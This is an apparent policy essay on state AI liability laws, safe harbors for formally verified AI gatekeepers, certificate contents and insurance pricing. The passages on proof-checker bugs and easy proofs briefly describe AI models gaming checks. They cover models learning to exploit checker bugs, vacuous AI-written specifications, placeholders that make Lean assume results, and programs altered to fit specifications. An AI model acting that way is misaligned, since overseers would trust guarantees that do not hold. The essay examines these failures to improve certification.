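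This gave companies much less. In a negligence case the victim has to prove carelessness anyway, and the evidence that proves it would usually also rebut the presumption. The developer in the boiler case would gain little, because the tenant has no good evidence against it. The management company would gain nothing, because the new version protected only developers. The presumption was also unlikely to save much in legal fees. The committee's staff warned that it could make court proceedings more complex.

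Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* also uses the term "rebuttable presumption", but for a much stronger protection: it would create a presumption against liability itself. The presumption would apply if a licensed IVO had verified the system and the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. To rebut it, the victim would have to show that the defendant committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct and that this misconduct was a proximate cause of the injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of both, which is a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

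The list includes intentional, willful or reckless misconduct, and misleading the IVO to obtain verification. It also includes breaking a condition of the verification, failing to disclose new risks or known weaknesses, and failing to carry out corrections the IVO ordered. Ordinary negligence is not on the list. In the boiler case, the tenant might win by showing that the company had kept the sensor warnings from the IVO. If the company had never inspected its sensors, and so had no warnings to disclose, the tenant would probably lose, even though a jury in an ordinary negligence case might well find the company careless.

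The result would change if the IVO had made regular sensor inspections a condition of verification. This part of the Ohio bill would suit formal proofs well, because a proof comes with a list of assumptions, and an IVO could turn each one that the company controls into a condition. The company would then risk losing its protection if it let an assumption become false.

Under H.B. 628, no company would have to seek verification (Maisva, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, 2026). The bill had two committee hearings in March 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*, 2026). Staff at the Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected it to affect very few civil cases, at least in the near term, because the technology is so new. If they are right, the presumption would also be worth little to most companies for now.

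### What California enacted

As amended by McNerney in January 2026, California's bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the new version, which would have set up a state AI commission to designate IVOs, and lists no protection from liability. The document's estimate of court costs still refers to the presumption, but this seems to be left over from the 2025 analysis. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered immunity, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

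In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed further amendments, including a clause on using audits as evidence. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop application requirements and criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The text contains no immunity, affirmative defense or presumption, so none of the liability protection in the earlier drafts became law.

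In the boiler case, the company could present its audit, the tenant could present the log, and the jury would weigh both. As the Consumer Attorneys had pointed out, courts could already consider such evidence, so the clause mostly spares the company an argument over whether it is admissible. The audit could also help the tenant. If the auditor had written that the proof depended on accurate sensors, the company could hardly claim it didn't know the warnings were important.

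Under the same law, a company is not liable merely because it fails to comply with one of these standards. This rule protects companies equally whether or not they hire an auditor, so it gives them no reason to seek verification.

Several accounts of SB 813 describe versions that never became law. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield", which fairly described the 2025 draft. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the enacted text, describes the abandoned commission. The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary and doesn't mention liability.

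### Connecticut's pilot and the Texas defense

Connecticut also treats verification as evidence, but with more restrictions. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The section takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. Some accounts say the pilot starts in July 2027, the date that BABL AI, an AI auditing company, reports for a similar pilot in an earlier Connecticut act.

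A company may use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that verification. It can't use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. The provision allowing this evidence doesn't apply to a company that acted willfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. In the boiler case, the tenant would therefore argue that ignoring three warnings was reckless, and if the judge agreed, the jury might never hear about the certificate.

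The restriction to personal injury and property damage could exclude much of what gatekeepers can now prove. The bill-paying firm's clients lose money, which American courts often treat as economic loss rather than property damage. The firm might then be unable to mention its verified gatekeeper in court, although ordinary rules of evidence might have allowed it. Similarly, IVOs in the pilot can verify protections against data privacy harms, but a company sued only for a breach of privacy apparently couldn't use the result. Ohio's presumption is also limited to personal injury and property damage.

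Connecticut's rule doesn't change what the victim has to prove, and it won't end a lawsuit early, so Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, seems optimistic in calling it "a meaningful market incentive". The state will have little evidence when it judges whether the incentive worked. Its evaluation is due by the end of 2028, 15 months after the section takes effect, and few lawsuits involving a verified system are likely to have reached trial by then.

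Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems intended for certain harmful purposes. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company can avoid penalties if it discovers its own violation, for example through adversarial testing. It can also rely on an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk-management framework for generative AI or another recognized framework. This gives companies a reason to look for their own violations. But the defense applies only to cases that the state brings under the act, so it doesn't protect a company from a private lawsuit, such as a tenant's.

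The table compares the rules that private plaintiffs could face, roughly from the strongest protection to the weakest.

| Rule | Status | Who gets the protection | What defeats it | Would the log help the tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025: affirmative defense | Abandoned | Anyone sued over a certified system | Intentional misconduct | No |
| Ball: immunity | Proposal | Developers, for misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Yes, because the immunity would not apply |
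| Ohio HB 628: presumption against liability | Bill | Developers and deployers | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury | Yes, if the company hid the warnings from the IVO |
| Aguirre: return to fault-based liability | Proposal | Developers and operators of advanced AI | Proof of negligence | Yes |
| SB 813, May 2025: presumption of reasonable care | Abandoned | Developers | Contrary evidence | Yes, against the company |
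| Connecticut: verification as evidence | Law from October 2027 | Companies with a verified model | Recklessness, misleading the IVO or ignoring its corrections | Yes |
| SB 813 as enacted: audit as evidence | Law | No protection, but either side may cite an audit | Nothing to defeat | Yes |

The California, Connecticut and Ohio texts don't mention formal proof, but they don't exclude it, since each lets an IVO propose its own methods. But the Ohio and Connecticut texts require an IVO to define measurable outcomes and to keep checking whether verified systems achieve them. These requirements suit an IVO that counts incidents or scores tests. An IVO that relied on proofs would also have to collect such figures, for example the number of burns per thousand apartments, which adds to the cost of verification. The figures might, however, reveal a fault that the proof's assumptions ruled out, such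 as a drifting sensor.

### Who chooses the verifier

All of these rules depend on the body that issues the certificate. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Strict verifiers would lose business to lenient ones, and the state would be granting a company legal protection based on the judgment of its own contractor. Staff at the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted the same race to the bottom. The danger grows with the legal protection a certificate provides. A lenient certificate would have been extremely valuable under California's 2025 draft, but it is worth little under the law that passed because a jury can ignore it.

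Fathom, the model's main promoter, has an interest in the outcome. It sponsored SB 813, and in 2025 it told the committee's staff that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. Fathom reports that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no corporate donations, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for money. A 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, responds to the objection about developer-paid verifiers, but Fathom funded the report, so it is not an independent assessment.

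To address this problem, Ball proposes that the government can revoke a lenient body's license if a developer it certified causes a major harm. Every other developer the body certified would also lose its immunity, which gives developers a reason to avoid lenient bodies and the careless companies they attract. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It might also fail if one body had certified most of the industry, because revoking its license would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and a government might hesitate to do that.

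Under Ohio's stricter bill, the attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified causes a material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest requires giving the IVO a chance to fix the problem first. This gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful, but it could also discourage them from verifying dangerous systems, since a single serious accident might close them down even if they had done their work well.

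When California designates IVOs, it must consider whether they are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates, but it may not accept a fee that depends on the result. This prevents a company from paying more for a favorable result, but a dissatisfied company can still hire a different IVO the following year.

A more thorough remedy would be to make sure the verifier's income doesn't depend on the company it assesses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a policy framework from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. If a regulator also assigned verifiers to companies, that would answer most of Weil's objection, though companies might be less willing to volunteer for assessment by a verifier they hadn't chosen.

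Formal proofs would help with part of this problem. A verifier can be lenient in judging whether a company's testing was thorough, and outsiders may never find out. It has much less room to be lenient with a proof, because anyone with access to the files can rerun the proof checker. But it could still accept a specification that leaves out important dangers, or a world model that wrongly assumes sensors never drift.

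## What a safe harbor for a proof would have to certify

If a proof rules out some kind of harm and all its assumptions are true, the harm can't happen and nobody will sue over it. A company needs the safe harbor only when the harm has happened anyway, because something outside the proof went wrong. So the law has to specify which of these failures the safe harbor covers. The safe harbor would be worthless if it covered none of them, but it would protect careless companies if it covered them all. A court can apply this rule only if the company's certificate states exactly what the company proved and what it assumed.

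### The contents of the certificate

The certificate should state the proved property twice, in the formal language that the checker reads and in plain English. Formal statements are hard to understand, even for specialists. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading verification researcher, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it. If the two versions conflict, the plain-English version should prevail, because clients relied on it and the company had the better chance of noticing the mismatch.

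The certificate would also have to state the proof's assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model. seL4's proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing channels, which let an attacker learn information by measuring how long an operation takes. A certificate for legal use should add who controls each assumption and how often someone must check it. For example, the owner of a boiler can inspect its temperature sensor but can do little about a flaw in the processor.

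The certificate should also list the software and hardware that the company trusts without proof, including the compiler, the operating system and the proof checker. Small choices can make this list much longer. For example, the proof language Lean has a command, native_decide, that accepts the output of a compiled program as part of a proof. Anyone relying on such a proof has to trust the whole compiler, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. It recommends specifying which methods a proof may use and recording the exact proof file.

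The code must be identified just as precisely. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, can identify the verified version. The company must also be able to show afterwards that this version was running. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it matches the system in the proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by ARIA's Ammann, replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, although people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. A court might accept a log that the company couldn't edit, in which the gatekeeper recorded its own fingerprint with every action it approved.

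The protection must lapse when the company updates the verified code, because changing a single line can invalidate much of a proof, as Murray and van Oorschot note. It should also lapse if the system is put to a new use or the company learns that one of the proof's assumptions is false. It would resume once the company fixed the problem or verified the new version.

### Harm that the specification leaves out

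A safe harbor for a proof should never cover harm that the specification leaves out, because a company could then gain by proving less. Such omissions are easy to make. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, and two of the bugs were in specifications.

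IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did discard duplicate requests, but it still passed verification after researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines. A payment system with the same gap could pay a bill twice and keep its certificate. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. A company and its clients could also disagree about what a proof covers, as these two groups of experts did.

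AI now writes many specifications, and it can copy a program's mistakes into them. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 903 incorrect programs from programming contests, along with each program's written requirement, and asked for specifications without mentioning that the programs were wrong. A correct specification would make verification fail, and each model produced one for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the others were unusable or failed verification for some other reason, so they would not have led to a false guarantee. But 33 of the 727 usable specifications from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 let an incorrect program pass, 27 of them because the model had followed the program's error.

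That is less than 5%, but only 126 of 500 correct programs passed when GPT-5.5 wrote their specifications. About one in five of the 159 programs that passed was therefore wrong. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, the rate would have been about one in eight. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the rate is probably lower now.

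Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Verified but Vacuous*. In their own system, Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the program and the proof. Depending on the benchmark, 11% or 15% of the verified programs failed tests that the system had not been given. The likely cause is an incomplete specification, although a faulty test could also explain a failure.

More AI review may not be enough. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to put part of statistical learning theory into Lean, the AI missed three false statements in several rounds of checking, and only a human noticed they were false. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. An IVO could reasonably require this of companies, though it would add to the part of the cost that AI has reduced least.

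AI-written specifications are already good at finding bugs. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that used them to find 249 bugs in 48 pieces of software, 207 of them previously unknown. The researchers had reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68. But finding bugs is easier than guaranteeing safety, because an incomplete specification can still expose a real error, while a guarantee is misleading if the specification omits one important danger.

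### Wrong world models and false assumptions

A proof can also fail in practice because its model of the world is wrong. In November 2012, researchers completed a proof that the seL4 kernel could keep separate groups of programs from leaking information to each other. They warned that their model would miss leaks through any processor state that the kernel never read. Within a month, Anna Lyons discovered such a leak on the type of processor for which the team had verified seL4. As Murray and van Oorschot explain, the kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could signal to another. The proof contained no error, but its model of the processor left out that piece of state.

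A reasonable model can suddenly become unreasonable. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way many processors run instructions before determining whether the program needs them. A careful company could have relied on a model that left out this behavior before the disclosure, but not afterwards.

The safe harbor should cover an error in the world model if the IVO accepted the model and the company had no reason to know about the error. A careful company can do little about such errors, so a certificate that didn't cover them would be of little use to it. Once an error becomes public, the company should have a short time to respond before its protection ends. The drawback of this rule is that people harmed by an error nobody knew about may receive no compensation.

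Assumptions within the company's control, such as the accuracy of the sensors in the boiler case, should get no such protection. Murray and van Oorschot warn that assumptions about attackers create a moral hazard, since people can make a proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker. The IVO should therefore decide how capable an attacker the proof has to consider.

### Code that nobody proved

Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connected the verified programs to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when only part of it did. Another bug let a client slip extra commands into a request. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols themselves and found none. Of the 555 bug reports they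 sampled from four unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocols. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

Tests of compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, had already given a similar result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which tests compilers on randomly generated C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that, by early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no such errors, after about six years of processor time.

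AI has since made this kind of testing easier. In a 2026 experiment, *Who Watches the Watchers*, a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking lean-zip, a compression program written and verified in Lean. One theorem shows that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the software on which compiled Lean programs depend, and the bug affected every version of Lean released until then. It also found a way to make lean-zip stop working through a part that had no specification.

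All three studies suggest that proofs improve the code they cover and that the remaining bugs are mostly at the edges of what was proved. Failures of unproved code should stay under ordinary liability, so that companies have a reason to test that code and to prove more of it. Where liability depends on fault, this wouldn't be especially harsh, because a company whose well-maintained operating system turns out to have an unknown bug can still argue that it took reasonable care.

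### Bugs in the proof checker

Three of the bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study were in verification tools. IronFleet relied on a separate program to run the verifier and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, that program reported success, even for code that was plainly wrong. In hardware, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes bugs that testers found in commercial tools that chip makers trust when they approve a design for production. Some could have led a tool to accept an incorrect design.

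Fonseca and colleagues' study found no bugs in the core of any checker. In 2026, however, AI helped people find bugs in Lean's kernel, the core that checks every proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that one version of Lean fixed a bug found with the help of an OpenAI model, and that a later version fixed three more found through adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a contradiction. As *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, someone who can prove a contradiction can prove anything.

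On July 25, 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that the Lean kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted it. Three days later, another user traced the false proof to a kernel bug. After the developers repair a checker, anyone can rerun an old proof, and a sound one should still pass. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, therefore overstates the problem when it argues from episodes like this that using software to check machine-written proofs only shifts trust to software that AI can exploit.

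A bug in the checker matters for liability only if the company's proof depended on it, because a correct proof remains correct even if the checker would have accepted a false one. People writing proofs were unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but AI developers often train models to produce whatever the checker accepts, so a model could learn to exploit one without anyone noticing. The safe harbor should cover a company that ran its proof through current versions of two independent checkers. The Collatz case shows that two checkers can be wrong together, but a company can hardly do much more. The company should lose the protection if it doesn't rerun the proof soon after a checker is repaired, or if the proof no longer passes.

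### What a certificate could cover in 2026

Proofs about neural networks themselves mostly concern narrow properties such as local robustness, meaning that a small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels, doesn't change the network's answer. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview, puts the limit for such proofs at roughly a million neurons in specialized cases. Frontier models are far larger. Even if the methods worked on them, a model proven locally robust could still give dangerous advice, and give it consistently however slightly the question was reworded.

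A proof about a gatekeeper avoids this limit because, as with PocketFlow, the proof does not have to assume anything about the model. A certificate could therefore cover payments above a set amount or messages to unapproved addresses, but not bad advice or fraud committed entirely through permitted actions.

Dickson thinks proofs about physical outcomes will remain out of reach for most of the serious dangers from AI. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a verification tool to check its software for certain internal flaws but had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson argues that a proof about a new virus would require detailed measurements of a human body and a simulation of that body over years.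 The leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in one very simple cell. He expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will help enough with modeling before it becomes dangerously powerful. Someone would also have to inspect the physical system continually to confirm that it still matched the proof.

Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For example, it could be enough to predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins can open a way into a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body, though this test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. A monitor could also compare the system's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if they diverged. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots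 and recommends it for things like electrical grids and supply chains.

A comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls proving non-trivial safety properties "risible" and says that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed in the guarantee. The second criticism is weak because the guarantee depends on assumptions, and operators need monitoring to learn when one has failed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety.

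The two sides disagree less about a safe harbor than they seem to, because both favor proofs about software with well-defined behavior. Dickson's point about inspection matters most for the law, as the boiler's drifting sensor shows. His argument about modeling has become less certain since he made it, because *Specula* shows that AI can now write useful specifications of complicated software. Human biology is much harder to model than software.

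Dickson also assumes that a guarantee means zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a limit on the probability of harm. A certificate based on such a limit would need an extra rule, because an accident could happen even if the proof and all its assumptions were correct. Suppose a proof limits the risk to one accident per 10,000 systems a year, and 10,000 systems are in use. One accident would be unsurprising. If accidents are independent, the probability of five or more in a year would be at most about 0.4%, so the IVO should suspend the certificate if that many occurred. The protection would therefore depend on accident reports from every company that used the system.

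### The certificate and the bill-paying agent

Suppose the firm that sells the bill-paying agent obtains a certificate for its gatekeeper. The proved property is that payments go only to suppliers on the client's approved list and that no single payment exceeds the client's limit. The proof assumes that every payment passes through the gatekeeper and that the client entered the limit correctly. The table applies the rules proposed above to a client who wants a limit of $10,000.

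| Payment | Why the gatekeeper didn't stop it | Is the firm protected? |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 to an approved supplier | An engineer left open an old payment route that bypasses the gatekeeper | No, because the firm controlled this assumption |
| $80,000 to an approved supplier | The client typed an extra zero when entering the limit | Yes, because the firm didn't control this assumption |
| $80,000 to an approved supplier | An unknown flaw in the processor changed the stored limit | Yes, until the flaw becomes known |
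| $80,000 in eight payments of $10,000 | The specification limits only single payments | No, because the specification omits this harm |
| $9,000 to a fraudster posing as an approved supplier | The payment met the specification | No, because the specification omits this harm |
| $12,000 to an approved supplier, two days after an update | The firm didn't verify the new gatekeeper, which confuses two currencies | No, because the update ended the protection |

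Because the firm remains liable for its share of the fraud, it has a reason to extend the specification. It could prove, for example, that no money goes to a new bank account until someone at the client has confirmed the change. The gatekeeper could enforce this rule without being able to recognize a forged invoice.

An unverified update should end the protection even if it didn't cause the loss. Otherwise the court would have to work out what the old version would have done. The firm can keep its protection by verifying each update, which AI has made much quicker. Urgent security fixes should have a grace period of a few days, or the firm might delay them to stay protected. Replacing the AI model need not end the protection if the proof holds for any model, as with PocketFlow.

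These rules leave the firm with little reward. The narrow safe harbor was worth $15,000 a year when it covered every payment outside the limits. If half of the remaining losses come from failures that the firm controls, the value falls to $7,500. A certificate strict enough to protect clients therefore makes a safe harbor alone even less likely to persuade the firm to verify.

### Proving easy properties

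A company that wants legal protection as cheaply as possible will look for something easy to prove. Murray and van Oorschot observed in 2018 that a business might choose a verified product to limit its liability, whether or not it believed the guarantee.

AI systems already produce many proofs that establish very little. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. On one set of exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those contained no general statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only basic properties, such as whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a separate specification. The original system's designers had not asked for such specifications, and a statement inside the program can also be meaningful, so the other proofs weren't necessarily worthless. In another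 of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returns zero passes.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 solutions because of a shortcut in a definition. In another project, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. People make similar mistakes. For example, one check in Chapar only repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. An AI could also change the program to fit the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that existing methods for generating specifications don't check for this. An IVO could catch it by comparing the verified code with the code the company runs.

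A narrow safe harbor reduces the reward for an easy proof, because a company that has proved only that its program never crashes is protected only from claims about crashes. But the certificate must define the covered harm by the property that was proved, not by a label such as "unauthorized payments". Otherwise, a company could prove that its agent never pays one blacklisted supplier and claim protection for every unauthorized payment.

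An IVO or a public agency could also set a minimum specification for each type of product. For payment agents, it might include approved recipients, limits on single payments and daily totals, and a ban on paying the same invoice twice. Companies would then have less freedom to choose a property that is easy to prove, although the IVO or agency would have to update the specifications as products changed.

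Testers can check a specification by deliberately breaking the program. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and then checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be incomplete. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function it altered. An IVO could run such a test and publish the share of broken programs that verification rejected. People would still have to judge which of the accepted programs were dangerous.

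### Neglecting risks outside the proof

Even a demanding proof can draw money and attention away from the dangers it doesn't cover. The firm that sells the bill-paying agent might cut its fraud team to pay for the gatekeeper. Clients might also become less careful if they hear that the product is proven safe. In 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's own website explained that the proofs did not guarantee this.

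A company may also have to change its product so that the proof works, and these changes can be useless or even harmful. seL4's proof against information leaks required users to disable device interrupts, the signals that devices normally use to get the processor's attention, which is a severe restriction for many products. The team also introduced a new way of scheduling programs for the proof, and it might have opened timing channels that the proof didn't cover. An IVO should ask which changes the company made for the proof and test their effects on everything else.

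The main remedy is to leave companies fully liable for harm outside the specification. A broad safe harbor would remove that liability, so such a safe harbor should at least require ordinary precautions such as testing, monitoring and fraud checks. The certificate should also include a short list of dangers the proof doesn't cover, and the company should have to show clients this list before they buy. Before renewing a certificate, the IVO could review the accidents since it was last issued and add the common kinds to the minimum specification.

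## How an insurer would price a proven property

If expenses and profit take a fixed share of every premium, an insurer can work out its price from the claims it expects to pay in a year:

premium = expected insured loss ÷ (1 − share for expenses and profit)

An insurer that keeps 40% of each premium has 60 cents per dollar left for claims, so it charges about $1.67 for every dollar of claims it expects.

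An insurer estimates the expected loss by multiplying the expected number of claims of each kind by their average size and adding the results. A proof lowers the number of claims of only one kind. The firm that sells the bill-paying agent pays for half the harm the agent does. Without verification, its insurer would expect $150,000 a year in claims for payments outside the clients' limits, and $50,000 for payments that are within the limits but still wrong. If claims for payments outside the limits average $5,000, there are 30 of them a year. The gatekeeper cuts these to three, or $15,000, but doesn't reduce the $50,000.

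The expected insured loss therefore falls from $200,000 to $65,000, and the premium falls from $333,333 to $108,333, saving the firm $225,000 a year. An uninsured firm would save only $135,000 by verifying, because it doesn't pay for an insurer's expenses and profit. The gatekeeper costs $250,000, which is more than either saving.

The true saving would probably be smaller. Some of an insurer's expenses stay the same however safe the customer is, and the insurer has to pay someone to read the certificate. If half of the insurer's $133,333 for expenses and profit is fixed, the firm saves $168,750. The three remaining claims could also be larger than the ones the gatekeeper stops, since they come from things like a payment route that bypasses it. If they averaged $15,000, the saving would be $175,000 even with no fixed expenses.

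### How far an insurer would trust the proof

All of these figures assume that the insurer believes the gatekeeper stops 90% of the bad payments. An insurer that has never covered a verified payment agent has no claims of its own to check this against. Actuaries deal with thin data by credibility weighting, which mixes the new estimate with the average for similar customers. The new estimate gets a weight Z, between 0 and 1, and the class average gets the rest:

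estimate used = Z × new estimate + (1 − Z) × class average

The class here is unverified payment agents, whose average loss is $200,000. At Z = 0.2, the insurer would estimate the loss at $173,000 and charge $288,333, which would shrink the saving to $45,000.

Insurance can therefore make a firm less likely to verify. An uninsured firm keeps all $135,000 of the claims it avoids, while an insured firm gets $45,000 and its insurer keeps the rest until the insurer revises its estimate. With a 40% share for expenses and profit, the insured firm gains more from verifying than an uninsured one only if Z is above 0.6.

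A low Z is realistic for AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no AI insurance product with a published history of how its claims developed, and two of the main sellers had been offering such policies for less than two years.

Z rises with experience. In a common version of the method, Z = n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of years of data and k is larger when claims vary more by chance. If one year of data gives Z = 0.2, then k is 4, and a single firm needs six years to reach 0.6. An insurer that pooled data from ten similar firms would have ten firm-years after one year, and a Z of about 0.7. But pooling works only if the firms have proved much the same thing, which is another argument for a minimum specification for each type of product.

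An insurer can also learn faster about frequent losses than about rare ones. A drop from 30 claims a year to three is obvious within months. But suppose a proof cuts the frequency of a disaster from once in 100 years to once in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster would be about 90% likely without the proof and 99% likely with it, so the insurer would learn almost nothing from such a decade. Claims data could therefore justify a discount for proofs against frequent, moderate losses long before it could for proofs against rare disasters.

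### Adding a safe harbor

An insurer doesn't need to charge for claims that courts will dismiss. Under a broad safe harbor, the verified firm owes nothing for the agent's payments and can drop its liability cover. It saves the whole $333,333 premium, which is more than the gatekeeper costs, so it verifies. The same safe harbor was worth only $200,000 to the firm when it had no insurance. The extra $133,333 is what the insurer would have kept for expenses and profit.

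The agent still does $130,000 of harm a year, though, and the clients now bear all of it. No liability insurer has any reason to estimate that harm, or to raise the price if the firm neglects its fraud checks. Clients could buy their own insurance, but at the same 40% share it would cost them $216,667 a year in total, and their insurers would have no contract with the firm giving them the right to see the gatekeeper's logs.

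The narrow safe harbor, which excuses verified firms only for payments outside the limits, was worth just $15,000 to an uninsured firm. It is worth far more to a firm whose insurer doubts that the gatekeeper works. Because the law excuses the firm from claims over those payments, the insurer doesn't need the missing claims data to estimate how many get through. It charges $83,333 to cover the other $50,000 of claims, and the firm saves $250,000, exactly what the gatekeeper costs.

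A strict certificate would leave the firm liable for failures it controls. If those failures account for half of the bad payments that get through, the insurer again has to guess how many get through. The table compares the savings with the unverified premium of $333,333.

| Legal rule | Premium if verified, insurer fully convinced | Saving, insurer fully convinced | Saving at Z = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
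| No safe harbor | $108,333 | $225,000 | $45,000 |
| Narrow safe harbor, strict certificate | $95,833 | $237,500 | $147,500 |
| Narrow safe harbor | $83,333 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Broad safe harbor | $0 | $333,333 | $333,333 |

Under the rules that save the firm the most, nobody with money at stake checks the proof. With the plain narrow safe harbor, the firm would gain as much from a nearly useless gatekeeper as from a good one, and its insurer wouldn't lose money either. The strict certificate gives the insurer a reason to care whether the gatekeeper works, but at Z = 0.2 the firm would fall $102,500 short of covering the gatekeeper's cost.

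### When many proofs fail together

The premium formula leaves out the cost of capital. An insurer must hold enough money to pay claims in a very bad year, which European rules define as the worst year in 200, and its investors expect a return on that money. The amount of capital needed depends on whether customers' losses are independent.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 verified firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, even a 1-in-200 year brings about 19 claims, so the insurer needs roughly $9 million beyond what it expects to pay. Now suppose all the risk comes from one flaw in a specification that the firms share. In 99 years out of 100 no firm makes a claim, and in the other year every firm does. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it needs $990 million of extra capital. If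 investors want 8% a year on that capital, it adds about $79,000 to each firm's premium, on top of $10,000 for expected claims. With independent failures, it would add about $720.

A real portfolio would be somewhere in between. A bug in a shared proof checker is probably the lesser worry, since most proofs would still pass once someone had repaired the checker. A danger missing from a shared specification leaves every firm exposed, and an attacker who finds it at one firm can quickly try the others. Minimum specifications raise Z by making firms comparable, but they also make firms fail together. An insurer could respond by capping its total payout for any one flaw, though customers would then be uninsured against much of the risk they share.

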